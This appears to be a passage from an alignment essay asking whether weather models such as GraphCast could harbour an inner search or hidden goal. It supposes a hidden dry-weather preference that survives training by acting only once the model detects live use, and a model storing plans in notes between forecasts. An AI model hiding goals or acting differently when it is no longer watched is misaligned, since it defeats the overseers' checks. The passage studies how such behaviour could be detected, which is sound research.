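GraphCast is a neural network, so it could in principle contain a search, but almost all the conditions that make an inner search likely are missing. The atmosphere is varied, but the same physical laws apply everywhere, so a model does not need a separate strategy for each storm. This keeps $N$ small in the toy model.

People leave traces in GraphCast's data, such as city heat and pollution, but predicting the wind does not require a model of how a mayor decides whether to evacuate. GraphCast has no input that describes its users or the computer it runs on, and it could hardly plan to stay switched on without some way to represent being switched off.

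GraphCast also has little room to plan over time. It passes only its weather forecast from one six-hour step to the next. To pass on any other information, it would have to encode it in the forecast, which would usually add to the forecast's error. A wrapper gives GraphCast no reason to develop its own search, because the wrapper already does the searching and was never part of GraphCast's training.

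Suppose that GraphCast nevertheless had a hidden preference for dry weather. If it acted on this preference in training, it would make errors on rainy days, and training would weaken whatever caused them. The preference could survive only if GraphCast acted on it solely in conditions that training never covered. Live starting states differ slightly from ERA5, so a network might be able to detect that it was in use. Training on ERA5 would have neither penalized nor rewarded a change in behavior at that point. Meteorologists could also detect a persistent bias toward dry weather by comparing the live forecasts with the weather that followed.

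Odd behavior inside a wrapper is not good evidence of such a preference. When direct optimization made rain disappear from GenCast's forecasts, the wrapper had searched for inputs that produced that result. Reversing the objective would test this explanation. If the search could make GenCast predict too much rain just as easily, a hidden preference for dry weather would be an unlikely cause.

A model trained on weather, electricity prices and news reports would be a harder case. To predict prices, it would need to anticipate how grid operators and traders respond to forecasts, and the news would include people's descriptions of their own goals. If the model also kept notes between forecasts, it could store a plan in them.
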